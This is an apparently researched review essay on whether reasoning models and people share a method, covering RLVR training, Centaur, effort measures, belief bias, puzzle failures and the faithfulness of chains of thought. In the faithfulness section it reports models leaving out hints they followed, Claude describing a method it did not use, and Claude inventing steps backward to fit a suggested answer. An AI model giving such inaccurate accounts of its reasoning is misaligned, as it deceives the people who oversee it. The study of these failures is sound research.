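Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that such totals hide real gains. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the kind of training in question.) They tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and some became solvable during training. The total still fell because the model became unable to solve a larger number of other problems. When they trained a model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, it solved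 more of the difficult problems within 256 attempts than the base model did.

A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it, since a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts has about a 60% chance of failing 256 in a row. But the experiment with restricted training is harder to explain away, and it suggests that the usual way of choosing training problems causes much of the narrowing. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems the base model rarely solved. Training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it has sampled the right one.

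"Sharpening" old skills and gaining new ones may also differ less than they sound. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a solution shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If a model gets each step right 70% of the time, it will complete a thirty-step solution about once in 44,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 98% per step, it will succeed more than half the time. The model can then solve a problem it was practically unable to solve before, without having learned any new kind of step.

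*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the effect of training depends on what the model could do beforehand. Training sharpens existing abilities, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of them. The experiments of Yue and Chen and their colleagues used models with 7 to 32 billion weights and problems with known answers. These experiments do not show whether any base model could have found the new proofs of 2026 in a practical number of attempts.

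Neither outcome gives much support to the claim that models and people share a method. If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens methods the model already has, those methods come largely from human text, so we would expect its working to look human. If reinforcement learning finds new methods, the reward favoured them because they worked, whether or not people do anything similar. Better evidence would be a resemblance to people that emerged during this training and that the text could not explain.

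### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur, the language model trained on people's responses in psychology experiments, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected data from 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text, with the instructions, what the person saw and which key they pressed. They then trained Llama, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, to predict the key presses. They kept Llama's own weights fixed and adjusted only a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total.

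Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur assigned a geometric mean probability of about 64% to the choices these people made, compared with about 57% for specialized psychological models, each designed for one kind of task, and 56% for the original Llama. Centaur outperformed the specialized models in all but one of the experiments compared.

Centaur also predicted people's choices well when a game from its training data was given a new story, with magic carpets instead of spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure. The training data contained no studies of logical reasoning, yet Centaur predicted people's answers to logic questions from a law school admission test better than Llama did. Binz and colleagues see Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

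Centaur's developers aimed for this match, so it is weak evidence that Centaur works as people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that the same approach could model any kind of behaviour, including non-human behaviour, and calls the result a model of behaviour without cognition. In one study, Centaur predicted people's choices with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's choices with 35%. That shows it had learned something specific to people, but it might have learned to predict the agent just as well from different data.

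In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur relies on understanding the task. They used the four tasks on which it best predicted people's choices. In one, participants learned which trees grow well in which garden and pressed one key to plant a tree and another to reject it. Liu and Ding removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to always output the letter J, or removed everything except the list of keys pressed. Without the instructions, or with the misleading order, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models on all four tasks. With only the list of keys, it did so on two.

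The misleading instruction is a weaker test than it seems. Centaur's task was to predict what a participant did, and the record still showed participants pressing other keys, so anyone predicting the next key from that record would be right to ignore the instruction.

The result with the bare list of keys is more damaging. A list of key presses has patterns of its own, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, and on two tasks, predictions based on these patterns alone were more accurate than those of models that psychologists had built to represent the task. A better fit therefore doesn't show that a model represents the task at all, let alone in the way people do. Centaur did use some of the missing information, since it predicted best with the full text. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute made this point in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, saying that the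 wider programme "is not refuted" but that the burden of proof had shifted.

Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than behaving as they would. Suppose a player chooses between two slot machines, and after fifty rounds the better machine becomes the worse one. The rule "she will do what she did last time" predicts most of her choices correctly, but a player who followed that rule would never switch. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur play this game by itself. It adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it stayed with the worse machine to the end. In another game, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues, however, had reported human-like exploration in the same game.

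*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* tried to show that Centaur's special training was unnecessary. In its experiments, ordinary language models received a file of information about the rewards in the spaceship game. The best of them assigned people's choices an average probability of about 58%, close to Centaur's 60% on the magic-carpet version. But when the file left out the reward for the current round, the two models tested fell to 50% or 51%, which is about chance. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how useful the file was than of whether Centaur's training was needed.

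The clearest sign that Centaur works differently from people is that it can do things they can't. In a news article for Science, O'Grady (2025) reports that critics object to its superhuman reaction times and say it recalls far too many digits. People can hold only a few items in mind at once, while Centaur can consult all the text it has been given.Elsewhere their answers may match, but digit recall distinguishes them, just as 15 × 23 and 16 × 23 distinguish two methods of multiplying. Its developers could train Centaur to forget digits as people do, but that would be another similarity they had deliberately produced.

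## Whether people and reasoning models find the same problems hard

A pupil who multiplies by halving does more additions for 15 × 23 than for 16 × 23, so the time she takes is a clue to her method. The length of a reasoning model's chain of thought might be a similar clue. Developers reward these models for right answers, not for taking longer on the problems that take people longer. A match in effort would therefore be harder to dismiss than Centaur's match with people's choices, which its developers trained it to produce.

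### Response times and tokens

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and reasoning models find the same problems hard. The researchers, from Fedorenko's group at MIT, gave both an identical set of problems and timed the people to the millisecond. For the models, they counted the tokens in the chain of thought because, as MIT News explains, a model's running time depends more on its hardware than on the problem.

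The problems were of seven types. Two were sums, in digits or in words. Others asked for judgments about logical arguments, how several things were related, or what was happening in short everyday stories. In the last type, the ARC puzzles, the solver has to work out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Sums took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens, while ARC puzzles took the most of both.

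*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reused six of the seven problem types and reports its main results for the model DeepSeek-R1 as correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no such relation. The correlation between people's average response time for each type and the model's average number of tokens was 0.97. Across individual problems of the same type, the correlation averaged 0.57.

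The first figure is more striking but less informative, because it rests on only seven points, one for each type, and almost any solver would spend longer on an ARC puzzle than on a sum. The second compares problems of the same type. A correlation of 0.57 is substantial, but it leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. The human samples ranged from 24 people for one set of logic problems to 310 for the problems about relations.

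De Varda and Fedorenko told MIT News that the match shows one way the models think like people, but not that the models recreate human intelligence. The researchers do not yet know whether the models represent information as the brain does, or how the models or the brain turn those representations into solutions.

Hu and Wang summarize an exchange between de Varda and colleagues, who found the match, and critics who wrote to the journal. One critic, Dujmović, compared a bird with a car to argue that similar behaviour does not imply a similar mechanism. Both take longer to travel further, for instance, but only the bird flaps its wings. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is real and needs explaining, but that it holds at the "rational" level and not at the level of the algorithm. In Marr's terms, people and models may face the same problem of deciding where effort is worthwhile,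 but solve it in different ways.

### What the effort setting and the carries show

Another group of critics, Vankov and colleagues, suspected that the models had simply learned to be wordy. They pointed out that a model may write at length even about 2 + 2. They also found that changing a setting meant to control a model's effort had almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks.

Hu and Wang used the same setup to test whether the match with people depends on the model's effort level. They ran two open models from OpenAI, with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights, at low, medium and high effort. The correlation across types of problem was about 0.89 at every effort level. Within types, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the task and the model, but changing the effort level hardly affected it for any one task.

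The unchanged match is weak evidence of robustness, because the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On sums, the average length was practically the same at low and high effort. Hu and Wang had said beforehand that an unchanged match would mean little if the setting did not change the length. Their statistical tests were also too weak to distinguish no effect from some effect. They infer that the setting only caps length, and that the models learned during training how much to write for each problem. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot show what would happen to the match if the models' effort did change.

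The arithmetic results are more useful. Adding 27 and 45 requires a carry, because 7 + 5 is more than 9, but adding 23 and 45 does not. People took longer on sums with carries when the numbers were written in digits, but showed no reliable difference when they were written in words. The larger model's token counts followed the same pattern, and the smaller model's did so less clearly.

This comparison is more like the one between 15 × 23 and 16 × 23, because a decimal carry adds work only for a solver that uses decimal digits. The carry in 27 + 45, for example, shouldn't slow a pocket calculator that adds in binary. The result is therefore some evidence that the larger model's written working follows the school method. But the model could have learned that method from the many texts that contain it, so the match doesn't show that people and models arrived at it independently.

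Hu and Wang also describe an earlier experiment, by Hu and other colleagues, which suggests that copying text does not fully explain the match and that reinforcement learning produces much of it. The researchers tested small models that had learned to imitate reasoning models' chains of thought. These small models still wrote long, orderly solutions, but their average correlation with human response times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

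A resemblance that emerges from rewards alone, with no human timings to copy, is the kind of evidence needed to support the claim that people and reasoning models share a method. But there is a simpler explanation. If a problem takes many steps by any method, a model that writes too few will tend to get it wrong, so the rewards will favour longer attempts. People will also need more time for the problem because it takes more steps. On this explanation, the resemblance is due more to the problems themselves than to any similarity in how people and models solve them.

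### Persisting and giving up

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found a difference that the overall match had hidden. This Wang, a different researcher from the earlier one, reanalysed the MIT group's data by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem, which removes the effect of difficulty.

The clearest results come from 400 ARC puzzles, with 4,091 attempts by people. Among people who tried the same puzzle, those who solved it had typically spent about 27% longer on it than those who failed. The reverse was true of the models, whose failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. Across these puzzles, the number of tokens a model used correlated only weakly with the time people took, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30 for the five reasoning models with enough data.

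Records of what people did on screen suggest that their failures were short because some people gave up early, though others worked hard and still failed. In the quickest quarter of failed attempts, people typically made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts contained more words of hesitation, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful attempts of the same length.

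The evidence for this pattern is weaker on other problems. On the everyday stories, the difference went in the same direction, but among people it was small enough to be due to chance. On one set of problems about relations, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately, but each model made only five to eight errors on that set, too few to support a firm conclusion. The data also include only one attempt per model at each problem, so the comparison is between different models rather than between one model's successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

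Wang attributes the difference to what each solver could gain by continuing. A volunteer who sees no way forward on a puzzle can save time by stopping. A model has no such reason to stop unless its training penalized long answers, so it may go on writing as long as another step seems likely to help. If this is right, people and models differ in when they stop, but not necessarily in how they search. Two chess players can analyse positions in the same way even if one resigns much sooner. The finding is therefore only moderate evidence against a shared method, but it does show that people and models can take longest on the same problems and still behave very differently once they are stuck.

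### Collecting evidence and using it

Response times and token counts are little help in understanding what happens between the question and the answer. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, tried to find out more with a game simple enough to describe mathematically. A player sees four buttons. One shows red on 90% of presses, and the other three show red or green with equal probability. After between 2 and 15 presses, the player has to name the odd button. In each round up to three buttons are blocked, so players can't follow a fixed plan.

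Bayes' rule gives the best way to use the evidence. Each red multiplies a button's odds of being the odd one, relative to an unpressed button, by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Each green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Suppose button A has shown two reds and a green, and button B has shown one red. A's relative odds are 1.8 × 1.8 × 0.2, or about 0.65, and B's are 1.8, so B is the better guess even though A has shown more reds.

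Forty-six people played 100 games each, and each model played at least 1,400 in a text version. People named the right button in about 61% of games, compared with 25% by guessing. The best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well, but the top quarter of people scored about 7 percentage points higher. Because the game separates choosing which button to press from drawing a conclusion, the researchers could work out how much weakness at each lowered a player's score. Longer reasoning made the models much better at drawing conclusions, and the best of them matched or beat people. It helped them only slightly in choosing which button to press, and skilled people were still clearly better at that.

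The researchers then fitted the same mathematical model to people and language models. One of its four parameters describes memory:

new memory = (1 − β) × old memory + new evidence

If β is zero, the player weighs all the evidence equally. A positive β means early evidence fades, and a negative β means it counts for too much. Another parameter describes how consistently the player picks the button that the remembered evidence favours. The other two describe fixed preferences for particular buttons and how well the player avoids blocked ones.

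With longer reasoning, most models moved closer to skilled people on this scale. Their memory parameter approached zero and their final choices followed the evidence more consistently. They even resembled people more closely than did models trained on human choices, such as Centaur. This is better evidence of similarity than a match in scores, since players with quite different parameters could get the same score.

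But skilled people fall on the part of the scale where players succeed. Any player that gets better at drawing conclusions will weigh the evidence more evenly and act on it more consistently, and so will move towards other good players. Models would therefore be likely to move towards people even if their methods differed. The equations also describe only how choices depend on evidence, so a person who keeps a vague running impression of each button and a model that writes out every probability could both have a β close to zero. The lasting gap between people and models in choosing what to press is more informative, because the models' choices depended less on what they had already seen than people's did.

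### When beliefs interfere with logic

Good solvers give similar right answers, so comparing their mistakes should be more informative. Psychologists have known for decades that people often accept invalid arguments because they believe the conclusion. One example is the argument that everything with an engine needs oil, cars need oil, and therefore cars have engines. The conclusion is true but does not follow, since things without engines might need oil too. People also tend to reject valid arguments whose conclusions they find absurd, such as the argument that all mammals walk, whales are mammals, and therefore whales walk.

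Earlier language models made the same mistake. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews the evidence, including a 2024 study in which Lampinen and colleagues found it in arguments like these and in a well-known puzzle about testing a rule. However, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT* (2023) had already reported that some human-like biases had come and gone.

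Belief now has almost no effect on how the best recent models judge logic. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models 160 short arguments. They measured bias as the difference between a model's accuracy when logic and belief agreed and its accuracy when they conflicted. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's smaller open model, were right at least 99% of the time and had a bias of less than 2 percentage points. One small Llama model had a bias of 47 points.

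The reasoning model Qwen3-Next Thinking appears to be an exception, with a bias of 28 points, but a flaw in the measure could explain much of this. Half the arguments used invented words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues counted those arguments' conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 arguments where logic and belief "agreed" were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 where they conflicted. A program that rejected every argument would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, an apparent bias of 52 points. Qwen3-Next Thinking rejected most arguments, including more than half of the valid ones.

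Poddar and colleagues suggest that the best models now work more like formal logic engines than like human reasoners, but they tested no people. The disappearance of the bias counts against the idea that these models judge arguments by the quick reactions that mislead people. It is weaker evidence that the models differ from people who reason carefully, because a trained logician can avoid the mistake too. When a model makes almost no errors, researchers also have few to compare with people's errors.

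Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, directly compared the errors of people and language models, using everyday situations instead of formal logic. They gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with two possible endings. In one, a drink or dish is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the drink or dish gets warmer or colder. 79% of people correctly answered "colder" when it was coffee, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

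Carelessness alone does not explain people's mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan retested a second group of 70 people on some of the questions they had got wrong, and they tended to repeat their mistakes. Ordinary language models also had trouble with many of the same scenarios. For a 12-billion-weight model from Google's Gemma family, the correlation with people's accuracy across types of scenario was 0.89.

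Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside this model. Each layer of a transformer has several attention units, called heads. Some heads responded mainly to the relation in a scenario, such as whether something was north or south of Ali. Others responded to the particular thing, such as a painting or a mountain, which makes no difference to the right answer. Switching off the second kind made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the first kind had less effect than switching off random heads. They conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and language models relies heavily on pattern matching and less on abstract models of how the world works.

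Of the comparisons here between people and language models, this one comes closest to supporting a shared method, because the errors are specific and the researchers traced them to a mechanism. But they found that mechanism only in the models, and people's errors may have another source. Listeners normally assume that a speaker mentions the stove because it matters, so they may picture the stew on top of it. A model trained on human writing could have learned to make the same assumption without working out everyday events as people do.

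The match was also weaker for reasoning models, because they avoided many human mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the scenarios right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, compared with 71% for people. Yet DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought helped to predict which scenarios people would get wrong. A model may therefore respond differently to scenarios that mislead people, even when it gets them right. Studdiford and Lupyan could not examine the insides of the strongest models, so they do not claim to know how those models avoid the errors.

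People and language models also differ in how they judge causes. Suppose a lawn is wet, and either rain or a sprinkler could have caused it. Learning that the sprinkler was on should make rain less likely, but people tend to lower their estimate too little. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* reports that most language models don't do this and follow the rules of probability more closely. People, by contrast, seem to allow for causes that nobody has mentioned.

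### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Even if human errors have been disappearing from the best models, those models might still make errors that people would not. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models break down in a revealing way. They tested models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that can be made steadily harder. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255.

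On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models were ahead on puzzles of medium difficulty, but once the puzzles passed a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the exact procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models might be facing "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning.

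Critics soon objected that the test did not separate reasoning from writing out long lists. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, and even at three tokens a move the list would take over 98,000 tokens, when the models were allowed only 64,000. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes preliminary tests in which several models wrote a short program to print the moves instead of listing them. The models did very well with 15 disks and used fewer than 5,000 tokens.

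The objection is right about the largest puzzles, but the models were already beginning to fail at eight disks, where the 255 moves fit easily within the limit. Small slips could explain much of that. A model that gets each move right 99.8% of the time would complete 94% of five-disk puzzles, 60% of eight-disk puzzles and only 13% of ten-disk puzzles, which need 1,023 moves. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply even if the model reasons the same way on every puzzle.

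*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) adds that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs made up of a person and their protector have to cross in a small boat, and no one may be left with another pair's protector unless their own is there. The puzzle can't be solved with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so a model that failed to solve it had made no mistake.

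Neither objection explains why Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong after about four moves in the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11. The same model could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of the river puzzle are rarer on the web, so the model had probably been trained on fewer examples. If so, how hard a problem is for a model depends partly on its training data, not only on how many steps the problem needs. That would make the model different from a solver who works everything out from the rules, but people also do better at puzzles they have practised.

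These models date from early 2025, so the exact sizes at which they failed matter less now. The suggestion of fundamental barriers also looks much less plausible, because models have since found proofs that had eluded mathematicians for decades. A model can therefore contribute to long chains of exact reasoning, but it might still make a mistake when writing out a thousand moves.

Shojaee and colleagues did not give the Apple study's puzzles to people, so the study offers no direct comparison with human thought. Many people would probably lose their place while writing out 255 moves with no disks in front of them, and some would stop early, as the volunteers did on the ARC puzzles. An experiment that gave people the same instructions and recorded their first wrong moves could show whether they fail at the same points as the models.

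## Whether written-out reasoning shows how an answer was reached

Newell and Simon studied human problem-solving by having people think aloud, and a model's chain of thought reads much like a transcript of such a session, with false starts and second thoughts. If both texts accurately described how the solver reached the answer, researchers could compare them line by line to test directly whether people and models use the same method. But written steps can differ from the ones the solver actually used. For example, a pupil who has copied an answer from a friend can still write a plausible calculation above it.

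### How researchers test a chain of thought

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. The pupil who copied wrote correct working, but it was not faithful. Working can also be faithful but incorrect, as when a pupil honestly writes down a mistaken method.

In one test of faithfulness, described in *Reasoning for No Reason*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to wrong answers, then checked whether models that followed a hint mentioned it. According to the Japanese science site 科学なるほど新聞 (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Brevity doesn't explain Claude's omissions, because its chains of thought were about 1.4 times as long when they left out the hint, and many went through the options one by one as if working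 towards the answer. The test shows that the text omits a cause of the answer, but the written steps may still have contributed, since the hint might only have decided between options that the model also compared.

Another test changes the steps themselves. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) slightly alters the numbers in a step and measures the effect on the answer, with the earlier steps either intact or also altered. It calls a step "decorative" if the effect is minimal. Suppose a model solving the pencil problem writes 168 − 135 = 33, then adds a check, 33 + 135 = 168. If researchers change the check to 34 + 135 = 169 and the answer stays at 33, the check was probably decorative. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps open reasoning models wrote on mathematics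 problems had minimal causal impact.

The most recent measurements vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a comparison of 12 open models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. It also cites a finding that reinforcement learning with rewards for right answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without lowering accuracy. This is unsurprising, because such rewards do not depend on whether the model accurately describes how it reached its answer.

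### Dots in place of words

Shortly before the first reasoning models appeared, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a model can sometimes do without readable steps. They trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list have a sum that ends in zero. The list 3, 8, 5, 9 qualifies, for example, because 3 + 8 + 9 = 20. The items in the experiment had several digits, and the same three items had to pass this test at every digit position. The model did poorly on long lists when it had to answer immediately, but it reached 100% accuracy when a row of dots separated the question from the answer.

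Each dot gives the network another place to compute, even though the dots contain no information. The network can add 3 and 8 at one dot's position and the remaining pairs at others. In the next layer, it can search at each position for a third number that completes its pair, and at the final position it can check whether any of those searches succeeded.

This works only for calculations that split into parts the network can do in parallel. If each step needs the result of the one before, the network soon runs out of layers, however many dots it has. Writing out each result would let it continue. The small transformer learned to use dots only when its training included written working that split up in the same way, and did not learn from ordinary working, in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

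Commercial models of the time gained nothing from dots, but some newer models benefit from them without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) asked models to solve problems such as adding 93 to Mozart's age at death. Adding dots or a counting sequence raised the accuracy of the open model DeepSeek V3 from 54% to about 72%. On short systems of equations, dots raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%.

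Brauer and colleagues also read intermediate values from inside the network. When a question asked for the sum of two numbers the model had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number typically appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers usually appeared but the sum did not.

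They then had the same model write out its working for the equations. Each intermediate value now appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it down. With dots, the values had formed across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. Writing out the steps therefore changed how the model computed, and on these simple problems the steps matched the computation quite closely. The experiments with dots show that readable steps are sometimes unnecessary, but they don't show that a model ignores the steps it writes.

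### Models trained on the wrong working

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tried more directly to separate the usefulness of written steps from their meaning. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. The written steps were a log of a standard search procedure called A*. The log records each square the search considers and the estimated length of a route through that square. A program can check every line of such a log, which is rarely possible when the steps are written in English.

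One model learned from mazes with their own logs, another from the same mazes with logs that belonged to different mazes, and a third from solutions alone. On new mazes of the same kind, they performed as follows:

| Training data | Mazes solved | Correct solutions with a valid log |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | None written |
| Solutions with their own logs | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Solutions with other mazes' logs | 83.3% | 0% |

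Irrelevant logs helped as much as relevant ones. The researchers also trained models on cave-like mazes, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. After this second stage, the model that had learned from correct logs solved 89% of such mazes, up from 56%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid log fell from 81% to 43%.

The experiment shows that intermediate text can improve a model's answers even when the text doesn't mean what it appears to mean. It is weaker evidence about how reasoning models normally work. The model with mismatched logs could learn nothing useful from their content, so it may have learned to use the log as the other transformers used dots. The model with correct logs almost always produced valid ones on familiar mazes, even though a single wrong line made a log invalid. On harder mazes it produced valid logs much less often, which suggests it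 had only partly learned the procedure.

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose laboratory at Arizona State University ran the experiment, told Quanta Magazine that models mostly do "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning. He compares the chain of thought to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025) also object to calling the text "thoughts", because the name implies that it resembles the steps a person would take.

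Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. He told Quanta that the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances "is reasoning like a human would", and he invited people to read its chain of thought. But OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Readers can't tell from it how closely the original chain of thought resembled human reasoning, let alone whether it reflected how the model reached its answer.

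Kambhampati's comparison explains why irrelevant text can help, but it does not fit long calculations well. If a later step needs a number from an earlier one, and the network cannot recompute that number in a single pass, the text has to contain it in some form. Written steps that play no part in reaching the answer are therefore more likely when a model could have answered with little or no working, which was not the case for the new proofs of 2026.

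### How a model adds 36 and 59

A model's description of its method can be wrong even when the sum is easy. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps, and found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the total at somewhere near 92. The other worked out the last digit, which must be 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give the right answer, 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

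When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such a guide.

Parallel routes also occur in models other than Claude. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found units in the open model Llama 3.1 8B that track the last digit of a sum and others that track the tens digit. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how the same model represents numbers as positions on several circles, like clock faces with different numbers of hours. The numbers 4, 9, 14 and 19 share a position on a 5-hour face but have different positions on a 20-hour face, so the positions together identify the number.

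In the addition example, Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have helped to produce it, and the example does not prove that chains of thought are unfaithful, as is often claimed. Anthropic's researchers found mixed results when they looked at working that came before an answer. Asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote that it was taking the root of 64, and the network's activity showed that it was. Asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When they suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards from that answer and invented steps to match. Their method captures only a fraction of what the network computes, so it may have missed a calculation in the cosine case, but this limitation accounts less easily for the backward reasoning.

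The example also doesn't establish that Claude adds differently from people. People learn the schoolbook method for adding on paper, but someone adding 36 and 59 mentally might instead add 60 to 36 and take away 1. To compare Claude's method with theirs, we need to know what people do as well as how they describe it.

### What people know about their own reasons

People's explanations can be wrong too. The classic evidence is a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly all denied that it had affected them.

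In another study, people memorized pairs of words, which for some of them included "ocean" and "moon." When later asked to name a detergent, those people were about twice as likely as the others to say Tide. They explained that it was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

These studies have the same design as the hint test for models. The researchers introduce an influence, establish that it changes the answers and check whether the explanations mention it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their judgements from common ideas about what counts as a sensible reason, rather than observing them. Their evidence was that outsiders who only heard about a situation tended to name the same causes as the people who had been in it.

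Despite this evidence, people may still know something about their own reasoning. The effect of position is a pattern across many shoppers. A woman who picked the right-hand pair could not see what she would have picked if the pairs had been in a different order, so she had no way to detect the effect. The studies also mostly asked people to explain quick judgements afterwards. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people are much more reliable when they voice their thoughts during a task without trying to explain them. Someone who mutters "seven twenties are 140" while multiplying is probably using the number 140.

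A chain of thought is closer to this kind of thinking aloud than to the shoppers' explanations, because it comes before the answer. Thinking aloud is the more reliable kind of human report, but the hint test shows that a model's chain of thought can still be unreliable. A fairer test would give people and reasoning models the same hints and compare what people say while working with what the models write. No one has done this.

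### Reasoning without the language system

Even an accurate report in words doesn't show that the thinking took place in words. Fedorenko's laboratory at MIT has tested whether thinking takes place in words by studying the brain's language network, a set of areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond to words and sentences. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought …*, combined brain scans of healthy adults with tests of people who had lost most of their language.

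PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language* reports scans of 29 adults. One task used arguments of similar length but different difficulty. An easy one is: if the block is large, it is not yellow; the block is large; so it is not yellow. A harder one starts with the same rule but continues: the block is yellow; so it is not large. The language network responded to both, as reading requires, but no more strongly to the harder one. In another task, people had to work out the rule that turns one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. Finding the rule produced slightly more activity in the language network than applying a known rule, but the increase from meaningless words to sentences was more than four times as large.

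Scans alone cannot show that the language network is unnecessary, since it might contribute equally to easy and hard problems. Two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, provide better evidence. They scored at or near chance on several grammar tests and had trouble working out who did what in sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet one found 19 of 25 number rules and the other 39 of 40, which is within the normal range. Both scored far above the average for their age on visual pattern puzzles.

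Two patients is a small sample, but such severe language loss is rare, and one clear case is enough to show that people can reason in this way without normal language. The patients did not take the test with verbal arguments, so the evidence on purely deductive reasoning comes mainly from the scans. *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, also from Fedorenko's laboratory, identifies frontal areas that support such reasoning and are distinct from both the language network and the multiple demand network. The multiple demand network is active in many kinds of difficult task, and it responded when people looked for the number rules.

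Some psychologists think people use language to think, because repeating words aloud can disrupt tasks that involve no words. Kean and colleagues reply that many of these experiments don't include an equally difficult nonverbal task for comparison, and that repeating syllables mainly occupies brain areas for hearing and producing speech. They accept that the language network might contribute too briefly for their scanner to detect. They also think words can help people reason as digits and diagrams do, by storing partial results outside the calculation itself.

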